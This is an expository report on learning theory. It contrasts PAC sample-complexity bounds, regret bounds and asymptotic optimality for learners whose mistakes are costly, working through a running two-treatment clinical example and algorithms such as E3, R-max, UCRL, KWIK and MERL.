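# Sample-Complexity Bounds and Asymptotic Optimality When a Learner's Mistakes Are Costly

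## What the two kinds of guarantee promise

A learner that has to act while it learns, such as a doctor choosing between drugs, a rule that assigns patients in a trial or a program that controls a machine, will sometimes choose badly, because it can only get the information it needs by making choices. Learning theory offers two kinds of guarantee for such a learner. A sample-complexity bound gives a maximum number of mistakes that holds with a stated probability and is known before learning starts. An asymptotic result establishes that the learner's behaviour becomes optimal in the limit, without giving a time by which this will happen. The difference is mostly technical when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes lose money or damage health, it matters more, because only the bound lets a planner budget for them.

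### Two treatments

Suppose two treatments for the same illness succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Patients arrive one at a time. The learner gives each patient one treatment and sees whether it works, but does not know which treatment is which. Each patient who receives the weaker treatment has a probability of recovery 0.1 lower than with the better one.

Thompson (1933), in *Likelihood that One Unknown Probability exceeds Another*, framed the problem similarly, aiming to keep the expected "sacrifice to the inferior treatment" small. Suppose the results so far make it 80 percent likely that the first treatment is better. Dropping the second treatment now leaves every later patient with a 20 percent chance of getting the worse one, and no further evidence will correct the mistake. Strict alternation gives half the patients the worse treatment. Thompson considered giving the first treatment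 to 80 percent of patients, so that the share matches the probability. Each patient then has a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent, chance of getting the worse treatment, but this chance changes as new results shift the shares.

Theorists now call this a multi-armed bandit, after an imagined slot machine whose arms pay out at unknown rates. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a "more worthy setting" for the problem and showed how slowly the losses can grow in the long run. A bandit has no changing state, so the learner faces the same choice with each patient, whatever it did to the previous one.

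A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what the learner has observed so far. Thompson's method of matching shares to probabilities is one example. A cruder policy, used below, gives each treatment to 400 patients and from then on always uses whichever cured more. If the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of settling on the weaker treatment is about 0.21 percent by the normal approximation.

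### States, value and the effective horizon

Many decisions change what comes next. When a doctor treats one patient for months, the patient's condition changes after each dose. The usual model for such decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kakade's thesis *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) turned the count of a learner's poor steps into a formal measure. It defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Those probabilities stay fixed and depend only on the current state and action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

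The value of a policy is the expected total reward for following it from a given point onward. This total may be infinite if the task never ends, so theorists often discount future rewards by multiplying a reward d steps ahead by γ^d, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

V = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that count. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 patients. If a cure earns a reward of 1, a policy that always gives the better treatment has a value of 60, compared with 50 for one that always gives the weaker treatment.

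Papers use different scales, which matters when comparing their bounds. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) uses the total as written above. Kakade multiplies it by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1, so the same two policies are worth 0.6 and 0.5. An accuracy of 1 on the first scale is an accuracy of 0.01 on Kakade's.

### Four definitions

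All the guarantees concern the sequence of gaps Δ(k), where Δ(k) is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner uses in step or episode k. An episode is a run of fixed length, after which the task restarts. If each patient is an episode of length one, Δ(k) is 0.1 when patient k receives the weaker treatment and 0 otherwise. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines the common performance measures from this sequence.

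Regret is its running total, the reward lost up to time T against the best policy started from the same beginning:

R(T) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)

For the two treatments, it is a tenth of the number of patients who received the weaker one, which is the expected number of cures lost.

Asymptotic optimality is a statement about where the sequence ends up:

Δ(k) → 0 as k → ∞

Here the gap can only be 0.1 or 0, so the statement means that after some patient the learner never again gives the weaker treatment, but it does not specify which patient. Bandit theorists also use a looser limit, in which only the average reward has to approach the best mean. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), Robbins gave the first such solution for two arms in 1952. His rule samples the arm that looks better, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it tries the arm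 it has sampled less. Lai and Robbins call a rule consistent if it meets this limit. A consistent rule can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose the forced trials fall on patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and alternate between the two treatments. A million patients then include 1,000 forced trials, 500 of them with the weaker treatment. More will follow, but their share of all patients approaches zero. Bandit papers also use "asymptotically optimal" for regret that grows no faster in the limit than the best possible rate.

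An ε-error is a step or episode in which the gap exceeds ε, a tolerance that the analyst picks. The count over the learner's whole life is

N(ε) = the number of k for which Δ(k) > ε

Each patient given the weaker treatment adds one to the count when ε = 0.05 but nothing when ε = 0.1. At the larger tolerance, a learner that never cures more than half its patients has a count of zero. Someone therefore has to decide which mistakes matter, and set ε accordingly, before the count means anything.

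Discounting complicates the count a little, because the value at a given step depends on what the learner does next. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 on the undivided scale, giving one patient the weaker treatment and all later patients the better one lowers the value by 0.1, which is not an ε-error. But if the learner is about to give the weaker treatment to eleven patients in a row before switching for good, it is making an ε-error, because the discounted loss is about 1.05.

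A sample-complexity guarantee bounds this count in advance:

P[ N(ε) > N ] ≤ δ

The learner makes at most N ε-errors, except with probability δ. The bound must hold for every problem in a stated class, and N may depend on the size of the problem, 1/ε and the logarithm of 1/δ, but not on how long the learner runs. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, where δ sets the "probably" and ε the "approximately". The 400-patient policy satisfies it with ε = 0.05, N = 400 and δ of about 0.0021 for a very small class, the two problems with rates 0.6 and 0.5 in either order. If the true rates might be closer together, 400 patients a side would no longer be enough.

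### Samples needed, or errors made

The phrase "sample complexity" refers to two different counts, and only one of them measures harm. The older count is the amount of data a learner needs before it can return a good answer. It goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which examines when a learner can, with high probability, closely approximate an unknown concept in a polynomial number of steps. Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. If the marbles come in S types and a learner draws 2h(S + ln h) of them at random, then with probability above 1 − 1/h, the types missing from the sample together make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, this is about 2,900 draws. No draw in this example does any harm, even an unlucky one.

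The same convention carries over to sequential decisions when the learner has a simulator, which theorists call a generative model. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* describes a learner that can query any action in any state at any time and receive a sample of the reward and the next state. The sample complexity is the number of queries. If a simulated patient dies during one query, the next query is unaffected.

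Kakade contrasts this with the setting in which the learner has no simulator and cannot reset the world, so it must learn from one unbroken chain of experience and face the consequences of its early mistakes. The important quantity is then the number of steps on which it acts badly, which Kakade calls the sample complexity of exploration.

The 400-patient policy must sample 800 patients before it can recommend a treatment, and 400 of them receive the weaker one. With another design, the two counts could differ much more. A bound on queries is still useful to someone who pays for data, and Brunskill notes in *How Close is Close Enough?* that real training examples are often hard or expensive to get. In the rest of this report, a bound on sample complexity means a bound on ε-errors unless the text specifies samples.

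### The bill at a fixed price

A learner's mistakes can do harm in three ways. Each mistake may do the same fixed amount of harm, such as an extra week in hospital, and the guarantees fit this case best. Most mistakes may do little harm while a few rare ones do an enormous amount. Or a mistake may be irreversible, so that no later good behaviour can make up for it.

If every ε-error costs c, a sample-complexity bound caps the total cost of these errors at N × c with probability at least 1 − δ, however many patients follow. For the 400-patient policy, the cap is 400c and holds with a probability of about 99.8 percent, so a hospital could set that amount aside on the first day.

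The cap doesn't limit how bad each mistake is, and it can fail with probability up to δ. Brunskill notes that a PAC guarantee doesn't constrain the actions taken during the N steps, so a planner has to assume that each is as bad as possible. In the 0.21 percent of cases where the trial leads the policy to choose the wrong treatment, the policy never revisits that choice, and the loss grows by c with every further patient. After a million patients, each of those cases has lost nearly 100,000 cures, compared with 40 in an ordinary case. The average over all cases is about 250 lost cures, most of which come from the cases where the policy chose the wrong treatment.

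A regret bound gives a total for each T, and that total may keep growing as T increases. Since each wrong treatment adds 0.1 to the regret, the total cost up to patient T is 10 × c × R(T). How fast it grows depends on the problem. Lai and Robbins proved that when the learner does not know the success rates, a rule that does well on every such bandit must have regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of patients. At that rate, the total cost for a million patients is about twice that for a thousand. For episodic MDPs, Dann and colleagues give the worst-case growth as the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundredfold increase in episodes raises the total cost tenfold. Under both rates, the average cost per patient or episode falls towards zero, but the total cost eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

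An asymptotic guarantee does not bound the number of mistakes a learner makes along the way. A learner that treats ten patients wrongly before it settles on the better treatment satisfies the same guarantee as one that treats ten million wrongly. Brunskill notes that Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, converges to the optimal policy under suitable conditions given infinite data, but has no guarantee for any finite amount.

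### Rare disasters and irreversible errors

When some mistakes do more harm than others, neither total regret nor a count of mistakes is enough by itself. Dann and colleagues illustrate the weakness of regret with drug treatment, where a few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many minor side effects. For example, a learner with ten episodes of gap 1 and a learner with a hundred episodes of gap 0.1 both have a regret of 10. If we count only episodes with a gap above ε = 0.5, the first learner has ten errors and the second has none. At ε = 0.05, the first still has ten but the second has a hundred, so the learner with the severe failures looks ten times better.

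Rare disasters are harder still, because Δ(k) is an expected loss, in which a small probability nearly hides a large harm. Suppose that one patient in 10,000 has a fatal reaction to the weaker treatment. Over 400 wrong treatments, the chance of at least one death is about 4 percent, and a bound of N = 400 holds whether or not anyone dies. The analyst can include the death in the reward, but this makes the bound much larger. Proofs of finite bounds assume rewards within a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. If a death counts as 10,000 times worse than an ordinary failure, fitting it into that range shrinks the difference between an ordinary cure and an ordinary failure by the same factor, and ε has to shrink with it. The bounds of Lattimore and colleagues grow roughly as 1/ε², so the guaranteed count increases by a factor of roughly 100 million.

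The definition of the count causes trouble when errors are irreversible. Kakade judges the learner only from the states it actually visits, against the best that anyone could do from there. Suppose a doctor treats a patient daily, and a single wrong dose puts the patient in a state where neither treatment can ever work again, which theorists call a trap. The wrong dose is one ε-error. From the next day on, the best achievable value and the learner's value are both zero, so the count stays at one. The learner also satisfies asymptotic optimality if that is judged from the states visited. Regret does include the loss, growing by 0.6 a day without end, because its baseline is the best policy from the original starting point.

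This is why regret bounds for a single unending run without discounting require some form of ergodicity assumption, as Lattimore and colleagues observe. Roughly, the learner must always be able to get back to where it was. Dann and colleagues instead use episodes that each last a fixed number of steps. Each new episode starts afresh, so the damage from a wrong action stops with the episode in which it occurred.

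## Proofs that bound the number of mistakes in advance

To prove a finite bound, a theorist has to show that the learner makes an ε-error only while it lacks some information, and that its actions tend to supply that information. If the amount of information to learn is finite, the errors must eventually stop. The proof takes a few lines for the two treatments, but it is longer when actions change the state, because the learner has to reach a state before it can learn about it.

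### Ranking the two treatments

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, then

P[ |observed mean − true mean| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Suppose the learner gives each treatment to n patients, then settles on the one that cured more. The true success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, so the ranking is right if both observed rates are within 0.05 of the truth. To get it right with probability 0.95, we can allow each observed rate a 0.025 probability of being further off than that. This requires 2 exp(−0.005n) ≤ 0.025, or n ≥ ln(80)/0.005, which is about 877 patients for each treatment. With probability at least 0.95, 877 patients get the weaker treatment and nobody gets it afterwards.

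For a gap g between the two rates and a failure probability δ, the same steps give

n = 2 ln(4/δ) / g²

Halving the gap to 0.05 quadruples the requirement to 3,506 patients a side, and a gap of 0.01 needs about 87,600. Greater confidence requires far fewer extra patients, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises n only from 877 to 1,659. The number of lost cures is n × g, or about 88 for a gap of 0.1 and 876 for a gap of 0.01. It grows more slowly than the number of patients because each mistake does less harm when the treatments are close.

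The learner usually does not know the gap g, but it can use ε instead. If both observed rates are within ε/2 of the truth, the treatment that looks better is at most ε worse than the best one, so choosing it is not an ε-error even if it is the wrong treatment. A trial with 877 patients per treatment therefore gives a bound of 877 ε-errors for ε = 0.1 that holds for every pair of success rates, while the 400-patient policy had a guarantee for only two problems. A smaller ε requires a longer trial, unless the learner has a Uniform-PAC guarantee, which covers every ε at once.

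The calculation requires more patients than necessary. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the normal approximation puts the chance of a wrong ranking after 877 patients a side at roughly 1 in 85,000, far below the permitted 1 in 20. Some of the excess arises because the calculation bounds the error in both means, although a ranking needs only their difference. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the difference gives 600 patients a side. Most of the remaining excess arises because the inequality must hold for any results between 0 and 1 and for any sample size.

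A better design can improve the constants in these bounds but not their rate of growth. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) builds on a theorem by Mannor and Tsitsiklis about a bandit with A arms, where one arm gives a reward with probability ½ + ε and the others with probability ½. For small ε and δ, any method that finds the good arm with probability at least 1 − δ needs a number of trials that grows at least as fast as (A/ε²) log(1/δ).

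### Known and unknown states

A learner in an MDP can't just try every action 877 times in every state, because some states may be hard to reach. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* uses an MDP that resembles a combination lock. The states form a chain, with the only reward at the end. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead back to the start. A learner that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally tries a random one may take an extremely long time to find the reward. With two actions per state and 20 steps to get right, a random sequence reaches the reward about once in a million attempts.

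*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), the first algorithm with a polynomial bound for general MDPs. Earlier results for general MDPs were asymptotic or assumed a reset button that returned the learner to a starting state. The convergence theorem for Q-learning, for example, requires the learner to visit every state infinitely often but does not provide a way to do so.

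When E3 is in a state it does not know well, it collects statistics by taking the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in that state m times, the state counts as known. The number m must be large enough for E3 to predict the return of any policy over the next T steps, where T is roughly the effective horizon times a logarithmic factor.

The accuracy the estimates need follows from Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma. Let S be the number of states and G the largest possible return over T steps. If every estimated transition probability is within about (ε/(STG))² of the truth, the predicted return is within ε of the true return. Kearns and Singh prove this by treating rare and common transitions separately. Paths that include a transition with probability below some cutoff b are unlikely, and contribute at most bSTG to the return. For all other transitions,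 an error of α in the probability is a relative error of at most α/b, which compounds over T steps but stays small if α is small enough. Setting b to the square root of α keeps both effects small. Since halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many samples, m has to grow as (STG/ε)⁴. For ten states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that fourth power is above 10²², so the bound, though polynomial, is too large to use in planning how many samples to collect.

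Next, the learner builds a partial model of the world. It keeps the known states and merges all the others into a single state that gives no reward and that the learner can never leave. If the best policy in the real MDP gets nearly all of its return without leaving the known states, the learner can find an equally good policy in its partial model. Otherwise, paths that leave the known states must contribute at least some amount α to the return. No path has a return above G, so the best policy must leave the known states within T steps with probability at least α/G, which is 1 percent when α = 1 and G = 100. The learner can find a policy that does this too.

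E3 therefore computes two policies from the partial model. The first has the highest return under the original rewards. The second is the best policy when the merged state has the maximum reward and every known state has zero, which makes it the policy most likely to reach an unknown state. The learner uses the first policy if its return is high enough and otherwise explores with the second.

The final step of the proof bounds the total number of exploration steps. Every unsuccessful attempt at exploration takes T steps, and attempts succeed with probability at least α/G. Each success brings the learner to an unknown state, where it records at least one new trial. With S states and A actions, it needs at most S × A × m such trials before every state is known. With high probability, the learner therefore takes at most a constant times S × A × m × T × G/α exploration steps. After that, or earlier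 if it finds a good policy without completing its model, its policy is within ε of the best one, judged from the state it is in then.

Brafman and Tennenholtz simplified this scheme in 2001 with the R-max algorithm. The reading list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* describes it as optimizing observed rewards plus uncertainty. R-max needs only one model and one computation. A state-action pair becomes known after m visits, and until then the model treats the pair as if it gave the maximum reward forever. The learner always follows the best policy in this model.

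Because the model is too optimistic about everything unknown, the value it predicts is at least about as high as the best achievable value. Let p be the probability that the learner reaches an unknown pair within T steps. The true value can fall short of the prediction by at most p/(1 − γ), apart from small estimation errors. If we allow ε/2 for those errors, the learner can make an ε-error only when p is at least ε(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a chance of at least 1 in 200 of trying something unknown within the next T steps. There can be at most S × A × m such trials, so the number of ε-errors is at most of the order of

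S × A × m × T / (ε(1 − γ))

The argument works because the learner seeks out whatever it does not know, which is also its drawback when mistakes are harmful. An untried drug combination that the learner can easily reach looks like the best treatment available, and may still look that way until the learner has used it m times. Bad results do not change this, because the learner leaves them out of its model until the state-action pair becomes known.

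### How far the bound can be lowered

Later proofs replaced the fixed threshold m with confidence intervals that shrink as data come in. Lattimore and Hutter analyse a version of UCRL (Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning), which considers all the MDPs consistent with the data so far and acts on the most favourable one. If its policy falls short of the best by more than ε, the predicted value must exceed the policy's true value by more than ε/2. The prediction is then wrong about something the learner is likely to come across, so following the policy brings information. The resulting bound on ε-errors is, up to logarithmic factors,

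SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ)

The best published bound before this one, by Szita and Szepesvári in 2010, grew with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), and an unpublished one by Auer in 2011 grew with the fourth. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, and without constants and logarithms, Szita and Szepesvári's bound is 20 trillion, Auer's is 2 billion and the new one is 20 million.

The new bound assumes that each action can lead to at most two next states and that the learner knows which two. Lattimore and Hutter believe this assumption is unnecessary but could not remove it without making the bound roughly S times larger.

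The improvement comes from a better use of variance, which Lattimore and Hutter illustrate with a two-state process. In medical terms, suppose a patient earns a reward of 1 on each healthy day and stays healthy until the next day with a probability p above 0.99. With γ = 0.99, an error in p causes an error about 10,000 times as large in the estimated value, so the learner must estimate p to within 0.0001 to estimate the value to within 1. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance and requires about 100 million × log(1/δ) observations. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, which is small because the outcome is nearly certain, and requires about 1 million × log(1/δ).

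Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors. For any policy, there is an MDP on which, with probability at least δ, the policy makes at least a constant times SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ) ε-errors. Strehl, Li and Littman had proved a smaller lower bound in 2009, but only for one class of policies.

The hard MDP has a waiting state, a decision state, a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. In the decision state, every action leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability, except one action that is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The learner then stays in that state for a long time before returning to the waiting state. Each decision is in effect one pull in a bandit, so the theorem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis applies and implies that the number of wrong decisions grows as 1/(ε²(1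 − γ)²).

The remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the waiting state, where the learner spends about that many steps at a time. All actions have the same effect there, but an ε-error depends on the value of the learner's whole policy, so each waiting step counts as an error if the learner will choose badly when the wait ends. With γ = 0.99, one bad decision can add about a hundred ε-errors to the count. A planner who multiplies the bound by the cost of one wrong action would budget far too much in a case like this.

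All these bounds contain a horizon, which is hard to avoid. Kearns and Singh describe an undiscounted process with one action that starts in a state with no reward and moves to a rewarding state with some small probability at each step. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, even a learner that knows the process fully has to wait about 1,000 steps on average for a reward. In the undiscounted case, Kearns and Singh therefore compare E3 only with policies whose average return gets close to its long-run value within a given time T.

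The problem is more serious when a task ends only on reaching a goal, such as a patient's discharge from hospital. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, study this case for a learner with a simulator. If every step has some minimum cost, they can bound the number of samples, but the leading term is inversely proportional to that minimum. If some steps are free, a policy can continue forever without adding to the total cost, and small errors in the model may add up indefinitely, so it is unclear whether any finite bound exists for the usual objective. For this case, they get a finite bound by comparing the learner only with policies that reach the goal within a fixed multiple of the shortest expected time.

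### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

The bounds so far permit a limited number of errors. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a stricter standard, known as KWIK. A KWIK learner receives a series of questions. For each one, it must either give an answer or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the answers it gives must be accurate to within ε. The bound applies to the number of times it says "I don't know".

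This standard can require a learner to say "I don't know" many times. Suppose a doctor has 1,024 candidate rules for predicting which of two treatments will cure a given patient, and exactly one of them is always right. A KWIK learner can answer only when all the remaining rules agree. Each time it admits ignorance, the outcome eliminates at least one rule but may eliminate only one, so the learner may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. In the worst case, the KWIK learner is the better choice only if an admission of ignorance does less than about a hundredth as much harm as a mistake.

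When outcomes are random, the learner can use Hoeffding's inequality to decide when to start answering. To predict both treatments' success rates to within 0.05 with an overall confidence of 0.95, the learner must output "I don't know" for the first 877 patients on each treatment. Someone still has to treat those patients, so KWIK learning avoids the harm only if there is a safe way to handle cases where the learner abstains.

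A KWIK learner can replace the threshold m in R-max, so that a state-action pair counts as unknown as long as the learner can't predict what will follow. This can save many trials if what happens in one state is informative about others. But in an MDP, the agent may have no way to see the outcome of an unknown pair without trying it, so the limit on "I don't know" answers again becomes a limit on ε-errors.

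### Arbitrary environments from a finite list

Everything so far relies on the learner returning to the same states. In a general environment, what happens next may depend on the entire history, and no history occurs twice, so counting visits is useless. Lattimore and colleagues solve this problem for a learner that has a list of N possible environments that includes the true one. Their algorithm is called Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL).

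MERL decides whether to explore by looking for disagreement. It considers the policies that would be best in each of the remaining environments, and finds the policy and the pair of environments for which the predicted returns differ most. The predictions cover the next d steps, where

d = (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(8/((1 − γ)ε))

This is about 670 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. If the largest difference is more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for d steps. If it is smaller, the remaining environments give nearly the same predictions for each of these policies, so MERL takes one step with the policy that is best in the first environment still on its list. This policy is within 5ε/8 of the best as long as the true environment is on the list.

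For the two treatments, the list might contain one environment in which the first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the second cures 50 percent, and another with the rates reversed. The predicted discounted return for always giving the first treatment is about 60 in the first environment and 50 in the second. The difference of 10 is far above the threshold of 0.25, so MERL explores.

After each exploration phase, MERL compares the return it received with the two predictions. For the more optimistic environment, it records how far the return fell short of the prediction, and for the more pessimistic one, how far the return exceeded it. It multiplies both numbers by 1 − γ to keep them within a fixed range. If the first treatment is better, the environment that predicted 50 averages 0.1 per phase, while the true environment averages zero. MERL removes an environment from the list when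 its running total becomes too large to be due to chance.

The proof depends on how fast these totals grow. For an environment with a wrong prediction, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of phases. Chance alone makes a total grow only as the square root of that number, and MERL sets its threshold slightly above this. A wrong environment therefore crosses the threshold after a number of phases of the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²), up to logarithms. There are N environments, and each phase lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the bound on the number of ε-errors is of the order of

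N / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

times logarithmic factors. The constants are very large.

Two complications make the proof much longer. First, the true return may be close to one of the two predictions. The phase then supplies evidence against only one of the environments, and MERL cannot determine which. Lattimore and colleagues use a counting argument to show that enough evidence must still accumulate against some environment. Second, MERL can make ε-errors even while it is not exploring, if it is likely to start soon, because the value of its policy includes the coming exploration. But if exploration is likely at many steps, it will happen often. Since the number of exploration phases is already limited, the number of these errors is limited too.

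MERL does not account for how bad a policy might be. It picks the policy with the largest difference between an optimistic and a pessimistic prediction and follows it for all d steps, even if that policy would be disastrous in one of the environments.

*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) also uses disagreement to guide exploration, but measures it between the states that different models predict. If the true dynamics are among the models and the learner can plan optimally, the method finds a near-optimal policy in large or infinite state spaces with a number of samples polynomial in a measure of the problem's structural complexity.

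Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better on every list of N environments. On many lists, however, a specialised algorithm does far better. For example, MERL needs a list whose length grows exponentially with S to cover all MDPs with S states, although the number of necessary errors grows at most as S². An observation in one state rules out many MDPs at once, and MERL's bound does not account for this. MERL may also be impractical to compute, since finding the best policies can take time exponential in the horizon.

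The bound also extends to some infinite classes of environments. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in any policy's value between them after any history. If a finite number of balls of radius ε covers the class, a version of MERL can test the balls instead of the individual environments. The same bound then applies to errors larger than 2ε, with N as the number of balls. Such a cover exists for every ε if the class is compact. Two treatments with unknown success rates between 0 and 1 form an infinite class of this kind, because a small change in the rates makes only a small difference to the value of any policy.

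Without compactness, there is generally no finite bound. Suppose a list fixed in advance determines which of two treatments will work for each patient, and any list is possible. For every deterministic policy, there is a list on which it always chooses the wrong treatment and cures no one, while a doctor who knew the list would cure everyone. More data does not help, because earlier patients' results carry no information about the next patient. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the class of all computable environments has no finite bound either, and that even asymptotic guarantees are usually unattainable for classes like these. A finite bound therefore requires ruling out most conceivable environments before learning starts.

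### Risk-averse objectives

All these results measure a policy by its expected return, which gives little weight to rare disasters. One alternative is the entropic risk measure, which replaces the expected value of an uncertain return X with

ρ(X) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

When β is above zero, the entropic value gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a treatment plan has a return of 100 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. The expected return is 99, but with β = 0.1 the entropic value is 46.

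*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) examines how much data a learner needs for this objective. They apply the risk measure at every step to the value of the next state. Applying it once to the total return would be easier to interpret, but could let the learner enter very risky states as long as the overall risk stayed acceptable. The recursive version discourages this, though it may be too cautious for some purposes.

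The learner has a simulator, so these bounds count samples. For learning the optimal values, Mortensen and Talebi prove an upper bound of the order of

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) × exp(2|β|/(1 − γ))

and a lower bound of the order of

SA / (ε²β²) × exp(|β|/(1 − γ))

again up to logarithms. The lower bound is the same for learning a good policy, and the upper bound is somewhat larger. There is a wide gap between the two exponents, but both bounds grow exponentially with the effective horizon. For expected return, the number of samples needed grows only as its third power. With β = 0.1, increasing the effective horizon from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the requirement for expected return by eight, but multiplies the lower bound for entropic risk by about 22,000.

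The formula for ρ suggests why. With β = 0.1 and a normal return of 100, a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting nothing reduces the entropic value by about 7 but the expected return by less than 0.005. To estimate the entropic value to within 1, a learner must be able to tell whether such a chance exists, and it will typically need tens of thousands of samples to see the event even once. A learner without a simulator would need at least as much experience to return an equally good policy with the same confidence, and any disasters in its sample would happen in the real world.

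## Proofs of optimal regret in the limit, and the large losses they allow

Most bandit theorists look for the policy with the lowest expected regret rather than counting ε-errors. For a fixed pair of treatments, they know the slowest rate at which that regret can grow as the number of patients goes to infinity. On average, a policy that achieves this rate gives few patients the weaker treatment, but there is a small chance that it gives nearly everyone that treatment. This chance is much larger than typical runs would suggest.

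### Why a good policy never stops testing

The limit depends on how quickly results reveal the difference between two success rates. Lai and Robbins measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for success rates p and q is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL(p, q) measures how strongly one patient's result favours p over q on average when the true rate is p, using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For the weaker treatment, KL(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, so after 100 patients the results are typically about eight times as likely under the true rate of 0.5 as under a rate of 0.6.

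The theorem applies to policies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the two success rates are. This excludes a policy that always gives the first treatment, which has no regret if that treatment happens to be better. It also excludes Robbins's rule with forced trials on patients 1, 4, 9 and so on, since its regret grows as √T. Let W(T) be the number of the first T patients who get the weaker treatment. For every policy that qualifies,

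lim inf E[W(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / KL(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 49 as T → ∞

If the limit already applied, the best possible policy would give the weaker treatment to about 340 of the first 1,000 patients, losing 34 cures, and to about 680 of the first million, losing 68 cures.

The proof compares the real problem with a second one, in which the first treatment still cures 60 percent of patients but the other cures slightly more. The policy has no advance information about which problem it is being used on. In the second problem, it has to assign nearly all patients to the other treatment, so the probability that it stops using that treatment early can't be much above 1/T.

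The two problems differ only in the results of this one treatment. Suppose that in the real problem the policy usually stops testing it after n patients. The results up to that point are typically about exp(0.0204n) times less likely in the second problem, so the policy also stops after n patients in that problem with a probability of roughly exp(−0.0204n). To keep this probability below 1/T, n must be at least ln T / 0.0204, or about 49 ln T. The policy therefore has to keep returning to the treatment that looks worse, and its expected number of ε-errors grows without limit as T increases.

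This argument fails if the learner already knows that the rates are 0.6 and 0.5 and only has to find out which is which, because the second problem is then impossible. For this case, Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) give an algorithm whose regret never exceeds g + 16/g for a gap g. With g = 0.1, this is about 160 lost cures for any number of patients. Regret growing at the logarithmic rate would take more than 100 trillion patients to reach 160, so this fixed bound is lower than the logarithmic rate only beyond that number of patients.

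Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that reaches the limit. Its leader is the treatment with the highest observed success rate among those that at least a fixed fraction of patients have received. The treatments take turns as the challenger, and the next patient receives the challenger if the upper end of its confidence interval is at least as high as the leader's observed rate. A treatment's interval slowly widens while it goes unused, so the rule eventually tries it again. Later policies such as KL-UCB have no leader and choose the treatment whose interval has the highest upper end.

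### When the limit starts to apply

The formula 49 ln T is wrong for small trials. With T = 100 patients, it gives 226 uses of the weaker treatment, and it exceeds the number of patients until T reaches about 275.

In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) describe three phases of regret. At first the learner can't tell the treatments apart, and regret grows almost linearly. A transition phase follows, and regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase.

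Their proof for the first phase limits how differently a policy can behave in two problems before it has gathered much information. Consider again the problem in which the weaker treatment is really the better one. Any sensible policy gives it to at least half the patients there. While the results still look much the same in both problems, the policy must give it to nearly as many patients in the real one. For two treatments, this yields

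E[W(T)] ≥ (T/2) × (1 − √(2T × KL))

At least a quarter of patients therefore get the weaker treatment as long as T is at most 1/(8 KL). For success rates of 0.5 and 0.49, this phase covers the first 625 patients. For 0.6 and 0.5, it covers only the first six, although simulations by Garivier and colleagues suggest that the linear phase lasts longer than the proof guarantees.

The last phase can begin very late. In another of their simulations, with six options whose success rates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, the regret of Thompson's method stayed below the asymptotic "lower bound" unless T was extremely large. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the limit. They also prove a version with explicit correction terms, but with the constants they chose, it gives no useful bound for our two treatments until T exceeds 20 trillion. The figures of 340 and 680 therefore indicate how regret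 grows, but do not give a minimum for any actual trial.

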